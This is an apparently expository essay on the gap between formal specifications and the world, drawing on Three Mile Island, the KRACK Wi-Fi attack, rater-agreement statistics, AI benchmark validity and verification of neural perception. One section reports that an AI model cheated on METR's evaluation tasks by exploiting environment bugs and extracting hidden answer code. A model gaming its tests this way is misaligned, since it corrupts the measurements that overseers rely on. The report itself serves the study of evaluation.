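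The plant also had no instrument that showed the coolant level in the core. The operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer, which was high even though the core was losing water. They were again relying on an unstated assertion, that a full pressurizer means a covered core. That assertion is false when steam forms elsewhere in the system, and the operators had never been specifically trained on when that happens.

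Other failures contributed more to the accident than the light or the missing designation. The President's Commission found that the operators' training was deficient, and that their decisions turned what should have been a minor incident into a serious accident. An almost identical sequence had also started at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio on 24 September 1977. Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty there, gives an account in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at low power, and the staff stopped the leak after about 20 minutes. At Three Mile Island, stopping the leak took more than two hours. The operators there would not have learned of the Davis-Besse incident from a written assertion at their own plant.

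Jackson's claim therefore holds in a modest form. Writing separate designations for the current and the valve would have made the mistake easy to see, and the evidence against the hidden assertion was available. This does not show that anyone would have acted on it.

### The Wi-Fi handshake

Most protected Wi-Fi networks in the 2010s used a protocol called WPA2. When a laptop joins such a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point, usually a router. In this four-way handshake, the two devices compute a new encryption key from two fresh random numbers and a secret they already share, such as one based on the network's password. They then use the key to encrypt the traffic between them.

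*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) gave a formal proof for 802.11i, treating each part of the protocol separately. It proved, among other things, that the key remains secret and that each device is really communicating with the other. In 2017, *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens) reported a flaw in what it described as a 14-year-old handshake that was "even proven secure". An attacker within radio range could make a device start using the same key a second time, which resets a counter. The encryption is safe only if the counter never repeats under the same key, so after a reset the attacker could decrypt messages without learning the key.

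The published theorem remained true throughout. The key stayed secret and nobody could impersonate either device in the handshake. But users care about whether strangers can read their messages, and for that the argument needs more steps. Other researchers had proved that the encryption method keeps messages private if the key is secret and the counter never repeats. The handshake proof supplies a secret key. Neither proof supplies the other condition:

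- From the handshake: the key is secret.
- Still to be shown: the counter never repeats under one key.
- From the encryption method: if both are true, messages are private.

In *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, the cryptographer Matthew Green attributes the oversight to the connection between the handshake and the encryption. Researchers had studied each closely, but apparently nobody had studied the two together. Green says the 2005 proof seems correct.

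The standard itself distinguishes between deriving a key and installing it. A device that has derived a key knows it, but can encrypt with it only after installing it. The handshake proof contained no term for installation, so nobody could use its vocabulary to ask how many times a device did it. A suitable designation would be

Install(e, d, k) ≅ in event e device d puts key k into use for encrypting messages

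With this term one can write the missing condition, that no device installs the same key twice:

∀e, f, d, k ((Install(e, d, k) ∧ Install(f, d, k)) ⇒ e = f)

Anyone who then compared the formula with the standard would have had to ask whether the standard guaranteed it, and it did not. This is easy to see in hindsight. The standard runs to more than 3,000 pages, and according to Cryptography Engineering it contains no formal description of the handshake's states, only scattered pieces of pseudocode. Still, engineers already used the word "install", so anyone who had started by listing candidate terms from the standard would have included it.

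A missing term was one of several causes. In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) list three simplifications in the 2005 work and conclude that any one of them would have hidden the flaw. The proof left out the properties of the encryption layer. It modelled each part of the protocol as a fixed sequence of steps, without the transitions that let a device reset its counters. It also included only the counter for the key that protects broadcasts, with the assertion that this counter always increases. This is an ordinary environment assertion, but it is false of devices that follow the standard, and an engineer could have refuted it by reading the standard or watching a device.

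This finding makes one defence of the old proofs less reassuring. Galois, a company that does formal verification, argued in *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* that the discovery of KRACK did not invalidate the proofs because they did not cover the behaviour in question, and that this limit was intentional. That is right about the theorem, but Galois also wrote that the earlier models matched the specification "as far as we know today", and Cremers and colleagues later showed that at least one assertion did not.

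Galois is more persuasive on how to report a proof. It warns researchers against sentences such as "we have proved this protocol secure", because mistakes can follow when readers think a proof is broader than it is. To the provers, "secure" meant that the key stayed secret and the devices identified each other correctly, but to nearly everyone else it meant that the messages were private. A list of designations next to the theorem would have shown readers which meaning the proof covered. Galois also argues that a proof should help other researchers decide where to look next by marking an area as clear, which works only if they can tell where the area ends.

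Cremers and colleagues built a more detailed model with Tamarin, a program that searches for proofs and attacks in security protocols. An analyst writes the protocol as a set of rules and attaches labels to the events that matter. The properties to prove can refer only to these labels and to what the attacker knows, so they cannot mention an unlabeled event even if it occurs in the model. Choosing the labels is therefore very close to choosing ground terms. The new model has a label for installing a key. One of its properties, simplified, is that if a device has installed a key derived from an uncompromised shared secret, the attacker never learns that key.

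They also changed an assumption about the attacker. Earlier models of this kind usually treat encryption as unbreakable without the key. In the new model, an attacker who sees the counter repeat learns the key. The real attack did not reveal the key, so the model deliberately overstates the attacker's power. This is safe because, if the attacker never learns an installed key even under this assumption, the counter cannot have repeated in a way the attacker could exploit. A false assertion can therefore support a sound conclusion, provided that it errs only in the attacker's favour.

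Without repairs to the protocol, the model produced the known attacks. With two repairs that Vanhoef and Piessens had suggested, Tamarin verified the secrecy of the keys and the identification of the devices. The more important repair forbids a device to reset the counter of a key it is already using. The analysis needed about 70 intermediate results, a few of which needed manual guidance. Tamarin took around two hours, nearly all of it on two results about the counter that the earlier work had left out.

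The paper neither proves nor disproves that a client can be made to reinstall a broadcast key, and the properties it proves do not forbid this. It also excludes side channels, such as information that leaks through timing, and mistakes in individual products. The paper states these limits, so the reader can at least see what the theorem leaves out.

### Smith and Fetzer on the limits of correctness

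Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, argued in "The Limits of Correctness" (1985) that failures of this sort are built into the idea of proving a program correct. His first example was from October 1960, when an American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive missile attack after picking up echoes from the rising moon. Its designers had not allowed for such echoes, and the warning system had presumably done what they specified.

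Smith distinguished a program's relation to a model from the model's relation to the world. A model is a simplified description of the world in terms of selected objects and properties. Logic has a developed theory of the first relation. Smith thought the second had no comparable theory and could not be proved, because every model leaves out almost everything about the world in which the computer acts. "Correct" in the technical sense therefore means only that two descriptions agree.

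In "Program Verification: The Very Idea" (1988), the philosopher of science James Fetzer argued that no proof can guarantee what a running program will do. He accepted that one can prove things about an algorithm, which is an abstract object. But a running program is a physical process, and people learn only from experience whether physical causes have their expected effects. The article provoked angry letters from computer scientists, some of whom protested that nobody in verification had claimed such a guarantee.

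In the terms used for the lift, Fetzer questions whether the machine satisfies S, and Smith questions whether E and R describe the environment. Jackson would reply to Fetzer that engineers have made computers regular enough to rely on. This is true for most purposes. One exception is Kr00k, a later Wi-Fi vulnerability mentioned by Cremers and colleagues, in which some chips kept encrypting and sending messages after a device had disconnected. The standard did not permit this, so the proof about the design still held even though the chips leaked data.

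Smith's argument is the more serious one for requirements, and designations do not refute it. A recognition rule is informal, so matching a term to the world can never be a step in a proof. Jackson accepts this. The best reply is that a written designation lets people inspect the gap between the model and the world. An engineer can dispute "the valve is shut whenever the current is off" only if the assumption is written down rather than left implicit in the wiring.

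Smith could answer that people inspect only what is on the page, and that no list at Thule would have had an entry for the moon. That is partly right, but the designers did need a way to get from an echo to a missile. Written out, it would be an assertion that every echo of a certain kind comes from a missile, and a reader could then ask what else might return such an echo. Claims containing "every" or "only" are good places to look for phenomena that have no term. For example, a reader of the zoo's claim that people get in only by the turnstile could ask how else they might get in.

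That reply works for phenomena that could imitate a sign or bypass a mechanism already in the description, provided a reader knows about radar, valves or fences and has time to look. It helps much less with the 2005 handshake proof, where a reader would have had to notice that installation was missing and know that it affected the counter. Smith's objection still mostly holds for that proof, and it holds fully for phenomena that nobody on a project has come across.

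## Testing designations before relying on a proof

Suppose a reviewer receives a formal specification, a list of designations, and a proof that any machine satisfying the specification will meet the requirement. A program can confirm the proof in seconds. The reviewer has to decide whether the designations are good enough for anyone to act on the conclusion, and can do so with five checks:

1. Every term in the formulas has either a recognition rule or a definition, and none has both.
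2. People who did not write a recognition rule can apply it and get the same answers.
3. For each assertion, somebody can name an observation that would refute it.
4. The list records a ruling on every boundary case that has come up.
5. Each rule has an owner and a date for review.

The checks are best done in this order, because nobody can apply a missing rule, and an observation cannot refute an assertion if observers disagree about what its words mean. The first three checks come more or less from Jackson. He does not ask for recorded rulings or owners, but he wants a rule to stay good enough for the system's whole working life, and somebody has to notice when it no longer is.

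### Going through the list

A short script can find terms that have no rule. What it turns up may look innocent, as in a requirement for an aircraft engine from Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025), in *Adventures in FRET and Specification*. They wrote it with FRET, a NASA tool that translates sentences in a restricted form of English into logic:

if ((sensorfaults) & (trackingPilotCommands)) Controller shall satisfy (controlObjectives)

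The translation works whatever the three bracketed terms mean. But nobody can tell whether an engine has met the requirement without a rule for what counts as a sensor fault. A sensor might count as faulty if it sends nothing, disagrees with its neighbour, or reports an impossible temperature.

Some passages can fail this check harmlessly. Anderson's (2001) lecture notes on software engineering list "rough sketches" as a kind of description alongside designations, definitions and refutable descriptions. A rough sketch is tentative and uses undefined terms. A reviewer can leave one in the document as long as no proof relies on it.

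Asking what observation would refute a statement is useful for requirements as well as assertions. Farrell and colleagues also verified software for a robotic arm that grasps spent rocket stages in space. One requirement was that the position of the servicing vehicle must never equal the position of its target. If "position" means the centre of each body, the two could collide with their centres well apart and still satisfy the requirement. A reviewer who knows no logic can find this problem by asking what a violation would look like.

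A ruling should give the case, the verdict, the reason, the date and who decided. In the widget warehouse, one might read: "A pallet left in the loading bay overnight has not moved until it passes the outer door, because the night count includes the bay." Without that record, the next storekeeper will decide the question again, perhaps differently. If a single rule has a long list of rulings, its term may, like "flight", name something too hard to recognise, in which case the writer should replace it with a term for something easier to recognise.

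### Measuring agreement

Authors are poor judges of whether their own rules are clear, because they remember what they meant. In *Domain Analysis & Description*, Bjørner (2025) gives informal characterisations that an analyst uses to sort phenomena into kinds by answering yes or no. He hopes they are precise enough for this but admits they may not be, and a small test would give him evidence either way.

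Suppose two storekeepers who did not write the rule for "stock movement" separately read the same 100 entries from the warehouse diary and decide whether the term applies to each one.

| | Second storekeeper: yes | Second storekeeper: no |
|---|---|---|
| First storekeeper: yes | 20 | 10 |
| First storekeeper: no | 10 | 60 |

They agree on 80 entries, so their raw agreement is 0.80. Some of that would happen by luck. Each of them said yes to 30 entries and no to 70. If they had handed out those answers at random, both would have said yes to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the entries and no to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of them, which makes a chance agreement of 0.58. Cohen's kappa is the fraction of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the two people covered:

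κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. A widely used scale by Landis and Koch labels 0.52 "moderate". Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, objects that the scale was made for human raters in behavioural science and has no special authority for evaluating AI systems. For a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, he recommends at least 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 where a score is used to decide whether a system goes into use. The storekeepers' alpha is 0.53. The two higher limits are Caban's own proposals, and any such limit is partly a convention.

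The counts are more informative than the labels. At least one storekeeper saw a movement in 40 entries, but they agreed on only 20 of those. The diary therefore records between 20 and 40 movements, depending on who reads it, which is too uncertain a basis for calculating expected stock. The result shows that the storekeepers share some understanding of the rule, so the rule is worth redrafting. With 100 entries, the 95% interval for kappa runs from about 0.34 to 0.71, which is too wide to support much finer judgements.

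Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. In each row below, two people disagree on 20 cases out of 100, ten in each direction:

| Both say yes | Both say no | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 60 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 75 | 0.80 | 0.22 |

If a term rarely applies, people can agree on most cases by saying no. Kappa corrects for this, but a tester can still raise both kappa and the raw agreement rate by choosing easy cases. It is more honest to draw one set of cases from ordinary use and another from known boundary cases, and to report the results separately.

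The author can use the disagreements to find what to fix. Suppose 14 of the 20 disputed entries concern pallets left in the loading bay. Under the ruling above, the answer for all 14 is no, and if the other six remain disputed, kappa rises to 0.83. Because the author wrote the ruling with these entries in mind, the storekeepers should repeat the test on entries that nobody used in the redraft.

Cohen's kappa fits this design because the same two people judged every case. Caban advises Fleiss' kappa when three or more people all give yes-or-no answers, and Krippendorff's alpha when some answers are missing. In his survey of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, 26 reported no statistic that corrects for chance agreement. The omission is clearly common, though the proportion may not hold for the field because he chose the papers to cover particular kinds of failure.

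### Agreement on the wrong thing

Two people can apply a rule identically even when the rule picks out the wrong phenomenon. At Three Mile Island, everyone who looked at the valve's indicator light would have given the same wrong answer. Caban writes, "Agreement on a distorted signal is agreement on distortion." He cites a study of AI agents in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of a benchmark's airline booking tasks, and any number of scorers could have agreed on those passes.

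Psychologists say a procedure has construct validity if it measures what its users take it to measure. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, examined the construct validity of AI benchmarks, which are sets of test items with a scoring rule. They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and compared how each benchmark ranked the models. Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models similarly, and their rankings should match less well with those from benchmarks that measure something else.

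BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, did badly on this comparison. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the passage does not settle it. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just reason badly. An agreement test cannot reveal this problem, because scorers will always agree on which option a model picked. Yet model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning tests than with rankings on other bias tests, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report for a new commercial model.

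This is good evidence that BBQ accuracy depends on something besides bias, but it does not show which test of bias is right. The other bias tests have not been independently validated either, and their rankings often agreed poorly with one another. Desai and colleagues point out that "bias" may cover several different things, and if so, we should expect weak agreement. They also did not account for general ability, which may raise a model's score on many tests at once.

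Desai and colleagues tested whether two benchmarks ranked models similarly because they shared a concept or because they shared a format, such as multiple choice. Format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138 for concept. When the researchers grouped the benchmarks only by whether a language model scored them, the effect of concept disappeared.

A reviewer of designations can therefore test a rule against another way of recognising the same phenomenon, if that way uses a different instrument. Asking a third storekeeper to read the diary would be a poor test because all three depend on what the diarist wrote. Counting the widgets on the shelves would be better. The reviewer should also name the nearest phenomenon that the rule might pick out by mistake, such as a booking for a delivery that never arrived, and look for cases where only one of the two occurs.

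Makers of benchmarks often skip this work. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), they found that more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition of the concept they were meant to measure, or no definition, and that nearly half came with neither an argument nor evidence that they measured it.

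### One set of runs, three results

Even when everyone can apply a rule, a reviewer should ask how much the conclusion would change under another reasonable rule. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an example in June 2026 after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate depends on the rule for deciding which runs count as successes.

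GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model does better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup, and it calculated the time horizon in three ways:

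| How METR treats runs with detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The model's behaviour is the same in all three rows, but the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. The intervals do not capture this difference. The interval in the top row reflects the uncertainty that remains once METR has decided to count cheating as failure, and its upper end is 40 hours, well below the other two estimates.

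Counting a cheating run as a failure can underrate a model that might have been able to do the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The figures also depend on how much of the cheating METR detected, since a run with undetected cheating counts as a success under all three treatments.

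METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Instead, it sensibly relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. If a conclusion changes with the choice between defensible rules, the reviewer should ask for separate terms, here perhaps "passed the tests" and "solved the task within its rules", or for a conclusion that doesn't depend on the disputed term.

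OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR writes that this review did not alter its conclusions.

### Keeping a meaning from drifting

A designation that passes every check may fail later because people have begun to use the term differently. This is ontological drift, which Jackson hoped designations would help prevent. Robinson and Bannon (1991), in *Questioning Representations*, argue that a design both gains and loses meaning each time it passes from one professional group to another.

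*Making Software Meaningful* (Meng, Namazov and colleagues, 2026) gives a modern example from Facebook, which let users react to a post with an angry face. Users took the click to mean that the post had made them angry, but for some years the ranking system treated it as a sign of interest and gave it five times the weight of a like. Users and Facebook could have agreed on whether someone had clicked the button, but they differed over what the click meant, and users could not have discovered this from the screen.

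Meanings also change over time within one product. Meng and colleagues observe that "following" someone on a social platform once meant receiving all of that person's posts and later meant receiving a selection of them, although the word and the button stayed the same.

To detect drift, the owner of a rule can keep the cases from the original agreement test and give them to new people at each review. If today's storekeepers judge a dozen old diary entries differently than their predecessors did, the term's meaning has changed even though nobody has edited the rule. The judges should come from every group that uses the term, because storekeepers may agree almost completely among themselves, as may accountants, while the two groups disagree.

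A change to a rule or a ruling also affects the proofs that use the term. If the warehouse decides that widgets in the loading bay have already moved, every formula stays the same and every proof still checks, but an assertion that was true last week may now be false. Somebody has to re-examine each assertion that contains the term. Leite, who is certain that any set of requirements will change, has argued since 1997 for a "requirements baseline", a continually updated reference that keeps its old versions and the links between its parts. Designations belong in such a baseline because they change too.

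### What tools record

Existing tools such as FRET help with some of this. FRET gives each requirement an identifier and can link a detailed requirement to the general one it came from. In the engine project, Farrell and colleagues started with 14 requirements in ordinary English and 20 test cases from an industrial partner. They ended with 42 formal requirements, and the links show which general requirement each of the 28 additions came from.

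FRET also keeps information about individual variables. According to a reply in *Variable mapping*, an online discussion of the tool, an engineer must give every variable a role, such as input or output, and a data type before FRET can check whether any component could satisfy a set of requirements. An internal variable also needs an expression that gives its value. That expression is much like a definition. An input is more like a ground term and should have a recognition rule, but FRET can run the check without one. An engineer can enter "sensorfaults" as a true-or-false input and get a result before anyone has decided what counts as a sensor fault.

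Meng and colleagues propose that each user action on the screen should also be a single function in the code and a single event in the log, all with the same name. A programmer and a data analyst are then less likely to attach different meanings to it. Meng and colleagues say that good programmers often aim for this but that, to their knowledge, nobody has pursued it systematically. The scheme works best for actions inside the software. If a warehouse program logs an action called "receive", the log shows that somebody pressed the button, but the staff still need a rule for when to press it.

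### Evidence that designations help

None of these authors measures whether explicit designations reduce errors or how much work they add. Jackson argues from examples, many of them invented. Farrell and colleagues report that FRET helped them understand and trace requirements in four projects, but they do not compare their errors or hours with those of a team that worked without it. Meng and colleagues illustrate their proposal with applications but do not test it against an alternative. The case for designations therefore rests on plausible reasoning and on accidents explained afterwards, which is weak support for any claim about how much designations help.

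A controlled trial would not be hard to design. Researchers could plant some false assertions in a specification and give it to two groups of reviewers, one with designations and one without. They could count the false assertions each group found and measure how long the work took, including the time spent writing the designations. If Jackson is right that readers without designations adjust the meanings of words until a sentence seems true, the group without them should miss more. The trial might also show that designations help with some terms and waste time on others.

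The time the agreement test takes is easier to estimate. If two people spend a minute on each of 100 cases, one rule takes three hours and twenty minutes of their combined time, and twenty rules take nearly 67 hours. That is reasonable for a lift or a reactor but excessive for a children's zoo. A reviewer with less time can begin with the terms in the proof's conclusion and in the assertions that seem most likely to fail.

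## When a trained model decides whether a term applies

The tests in the last section relied on people, who read diary entries or counted widgets and judged whether a term applied. A car that must brake for pedestrians needs such a judgement many times a second, and nobody on board can supply it. The designation itself is easy to write:

Pedestrian(x, t) ≅ at time t, x is a person using the road on foot or in a wheelchair

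Most drivers could apply this rule with few hard cases. But the machine shares only the pixel values from its camera with the environment, not the pedestrians themselves, so something has to decide from those values whether the term applies. A recogniser is whatever makes this decision in practice, and it may be a person, a sensor, a program or a trained model. In the lift, the recogniser for "the car is near floor 2" is a sensor, and an engineer can state its range in inches. For pedestrians it is usually a neural network, a program that developers produce by adjusting a very large number of parameters to fit examples. Nobody can state the network's range so simply, because its errors may depend on anything in the picture.

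### A formula for "pedestrian"

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, gave an early statement of the difficulty. They were adapting ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, to software that learns from examples. The standard assumes that developers can completely specify what each component must do. To see how far a specification could go, they wrote a condition that should be enough to make something in an image I a pedestrian:

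Ped1(I) ≡ Object(I) ∧ ∃l, l′, t, a, a′, h ∈ I (Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′) ∧ l ≠ l′ ∧ a ≠ a′)

To check an array of pixels against this formula, a program must first find the legs, torso, arms and head, and these are as hard to specify as "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki call this a grounding problem. Defining a leg by its thigh and knee would raise the same problem for those parts. People can end the chain of definitions at words they already apply in the same way, but a program that starts from pixels has no such words.

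The formula also does not require the head to be connected to anything, and it omits the standing posture that the English version includes. Both faults are easy to repair, but the repaired condition would still miss a person in a wheelchair or one whose head is behind a lamp post, and it would accept a mannequin in a shop window.

Salay and Czarnecki advise developers to avoid machine learning where they can. A programmer can meet the requirement "Detect obstacles within 10 meters" with radar or laser sensors, and it often suffices because every pedestrian is an obstacle. It is not enough when a car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and must identify which one is a person. For such cases they recommend a partial specification and explicit requirements on the training data. Without a specification, only about half of the verification and testing methods in the standard remain usable,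 by their weighted count.

Later researchers have mostly accepted the learned recogniser and asked what they can prove about a system that contains one.

### A network inside the specification

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, put a network into the formula itself. In their example, a network f turns camera images into driving commands, and the car must slow down at stop signs. They would train a second network, g, only to detect stop signs, and then write for every image x:

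g(x) = yes ⇒ f(x) = decelerate

Every symbol now has an exact meaning, because a trained network is a long arithmetic formula. A verifier translates both networks into constraints on real numbers and searches for an image on which g outputs "yes" and f outputs something other than "decelerate". If no such image exists, the rule holds for every possible image, not just those in a test set.

In Jackson's terms, "g(x) = yes" is a defined term, since anyone can compute it from the pixels, while "a stop sign is ahead" is still a ground term with its own recognition rule. The claim that g outputs "yes" exactly when a stop sign is ahead is an environment assertion. The verifier does not check this assertion, which is probably false of every detector trained so far.

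Xie and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits and German traffic signs instead of a car. In the simplest rule they checked, f must output class c whenever g detects class c. The networks were tiny, with three hidden layers of 10 or 12 neurons in f, and the traffic-sign images were 16 by 16 pixels. For the digits, the verifier ran out of time once and otherwise found a counterexample. For the traffic signs, it proved the simplest rule for every network. Xie and colleagues suspect that the rule held because of the low resolution, since they had done nothing in training to enforce it. A reviewer would also want to see an image on which g outputs "yes", because if g never did, the rule would be vacuous. Such an image is presumably easy to find, but the paper does not mention one.

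A second rule uses a learned term to exclude unrealistic images. Verifiers often return counterexamples that look like random noise, which no camera would produce. Xie and colleagues added an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input and does so badly for unfamiliar images. They limited the rule to images that the autoencoder reproduced well. The counterexamples then looked like digits, and a developer could learn from them.

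### Terms taken from captions

Training a separate network for every term is laborious. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, took their terms from CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. CLIP turns both into vectors, and an image's vector points in nearly the same direction as the vectors of captions that fit it. "Metallic" becomes the average vector of captions such as "a photo of a metallic object", and the smaller the angle between that vector and an image's, the more strongly the concept is present. A rule can then compare two concepts:

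predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears

It means that whenever the classifier outputs "truck", wheels are more strongly present in the image than ears. The aim is to check whether the classifier reaches its answer for sensible reasons.

The classifier was ResNet18, a standard image network, and the pictures came from RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 images in ten classes that people had labelled with 18 attributes. Six attributes, such as wheels and metallic, are relevant to trucks and twelve are not. Pairing each relevant attribute with each irrelevant one gives 72 comparisons for trucks, and there are 522 across all ten classes. ResNet18 has its own internal vectors, so the team fitted a map from these to CLIP's. The map accounts for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors on the test images.

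Before proving anything, Mangal and colleagues checked how often the comparisons held on test pictures of each class. For trucks they held at high rates, except for those involving the concept "text". This check serves as an agreement test, because people supplied the classes and attributes. Mangal and colleagues describe the proofs themselves as "sound only with respect to the interpretation given to the predicates". The same is true of any proof, but here CLIP and the map supply the interpretation, and either can be wrong. CLIP classified one picture of a plane correctly, but ResNet18's vector for the same picture was classified as a ship after being passed through the map.

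The verifier took at most a few seconds per rule, but few rules held without exception. Mangal and colleagues first checked the rules over the whole range of internal vectors that truck pictures produce, then over the narrower range produced by pictures that ResNet18 classified correctly, and finally over 11 smaller regions of that range. The violations shrank at each step. In two of the 11 regions every rule held exactly, but each contained only one point, so the proof covered no more than a single test would have. Mangal and colleagues conclude that proofs are possible for large models but hold only in small regions. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) uses vision-language models to debug networks and analyse them at run time.

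### Checking one network against another

In both methods, one network defines the term used to check another, which looks circular. Suppose f and g both learned from summer photographs, and both fail to recognize a sign half covered with snow. Then g outputs "no", the rule does not apply, and the proof still holds even though the car drives past the sign. Xie and colleagues therefore advise training g on different data, and preferably with a different architecture. This makes shared errors less likely, but it cannot make the two networks' errors independent, because the same snow covers the sign for both.

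The proof is still informative if somebody tests g against the world. If f decelerates whenever g outputs "yes", then f can fail at a real stop sign only where g fails too. So if g misses 1% of real signs, f misses at most 1% of them under the same conditions. For a single car, an engineer with labelled pictures for testing g could test f on them directly instead. But Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators or certification bodies might supply specification networks, and then one thorough test of g would give a bound for every manufacturer's f.

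By the same reasoning, g would be useless as a backup in that car, because it misses every sign that f misses.

A failed proof that two networks agree can be more informative than a successful one. Each counterexample is an image on which they disagree, and a person who looks at it can judge, independently of both networks, which one is wrong or whether the image is noise. If the networks agree everywhere, there are no such images, and only a check against labelled pictures can reveal errors they share.

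### Replacing perception with its error rates

A third approach admits from the start that the recogniser makes mistakes, and puts the rate of those mistakes into the proof. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied it to an experimental Boeing system that steers a plane along a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet takes a camera picture and outputs the plane's distance from the centre line and its heading. The analysis removes the camera and the network, and substitutes a table of how often the network outputs each answer for each true state. The heading part of the table, from 11,108 images, is:

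| True heading | Images | Output "straight" | Output "left" | Output "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

Together with simple models of the controller and the plane's motion, this gives a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present one. The program PRISM then computes the probability that the plane strays more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees. A regulator can compare this probability of failure with a limit.

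This approach comes closest to Jackson's treatment of the lift. The plane's true heading and the network's output are separate terms, and the claim that connects them can be false. Păsăreanu and colleagues also state the claim's assumption that the test images are independent samples from a distribution that does not change in use.

Adding a guard that rejects images on which TaxiNet is likely to be wrong lowered the computed probability of an error. About 82% of the images passed the guard, and on those TaxiNet's accuracy rose from 70% to 76% for heading and from 62% to 66% for position.

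The probabilities in the table are estimated from a finite set of images, so they may be wrong. None of the 2,101 images with a left heading produced the output "right", but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 700. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals for the final probability but left out transitions that never occurred in the data, and the calculation could not get past four steps within two hours. PRISM handled 30 steps in a tenth of a second when it used single estimates instead of intervals.

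In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) go further by giving the model checker a range for each error rate. In their example, a car brakes automatically for a stationary obstacle only if the network detects it. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and compute a confidence interval for the detection rate in each. To be 95% confident about 20 bins at once, they would need a 99.75% interval for each.

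Cleaveland and colleagues then widen every interval, because the detection rate also changes within a bin. In their simulated detector it is 62% at 30 metres and 38% at 40 metres, so a single average of about 50% for that bin would overstate the detection rate for a car at the far end. They estimate the change across the bin, here about 24 percentage points, and extend the interval by that amount at both ends. In one scenario, the computed range contained the true safety probability at every bin width they tried, whereas without the widening it did so only for very small bins. They also report conservative results for the YOLO11 object detector in a driving simulator.

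Their guarantee assumes that the widening is at least as large as the real change. They say this largely held in their case studies and leave the theory to future work.

Error rates can also help developers design a controller. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and Mangal, 2024) starts from a Markov model that includes the network's uncertainty, and synthesises a controller that satisfies the requirements in that model by construction. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends the method to produce a new controller while the robot runs, after developers update its network. Both methods guarantee the requirements in the model, and the guarantee holds for the robot only as far as the error rates do.

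### Three misses in a row

Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 5% of the time on a single frame, and the car can still stop after one or two misses but not after three. If the errors are independent, the probability of three misses in a row is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

If the errors always coincide, a detector that misses the first frame misses the next two as well, and the probability is 0.05. That is 400 times as high. In 100,000 encounters, the car would fail to stop about 12 times in one case and 5,000 times in the other. Both cases fit a measured error rate of 5% per frame, and a proof that uses only that rate cannot show which is true. There are also cases in between:

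| How the errors are related | Three misses in a row | Compared with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.000125 | 1 |
| In fog, one encounter in ten, the detector misses 41%; otherwise 1% | 0.0069 | 55 times |
| After each miss, the next frame is a miss half the time | 0.0125 | 100 times |
| They always coincide | 0.05 | 400 times |

Giving the error rate as a range does not solve this. If the model allows an error rate from 3% to 7% at each frame, regardless of earlier frames, the worst case is 0.07 cubed, or about 0.00034. That is still far below every row of the table except the first.

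The taxiing model contains the same assumption twice. Suppose the plane is far to the left and heading left. It leaves the taxiway at the next step if the controller steers straight ahead, which happens only if TaxiNet mistakes the position for the centre (38.2% probability) and the heading for straight (4.3%). The model multiplies these probabilities to get 1.6%. If one bad picture caused both errors, the figure could be as high as 4.3%. Păsăreanu and colleagues mention this simplification and say that a table for position and heading together would be more precise.

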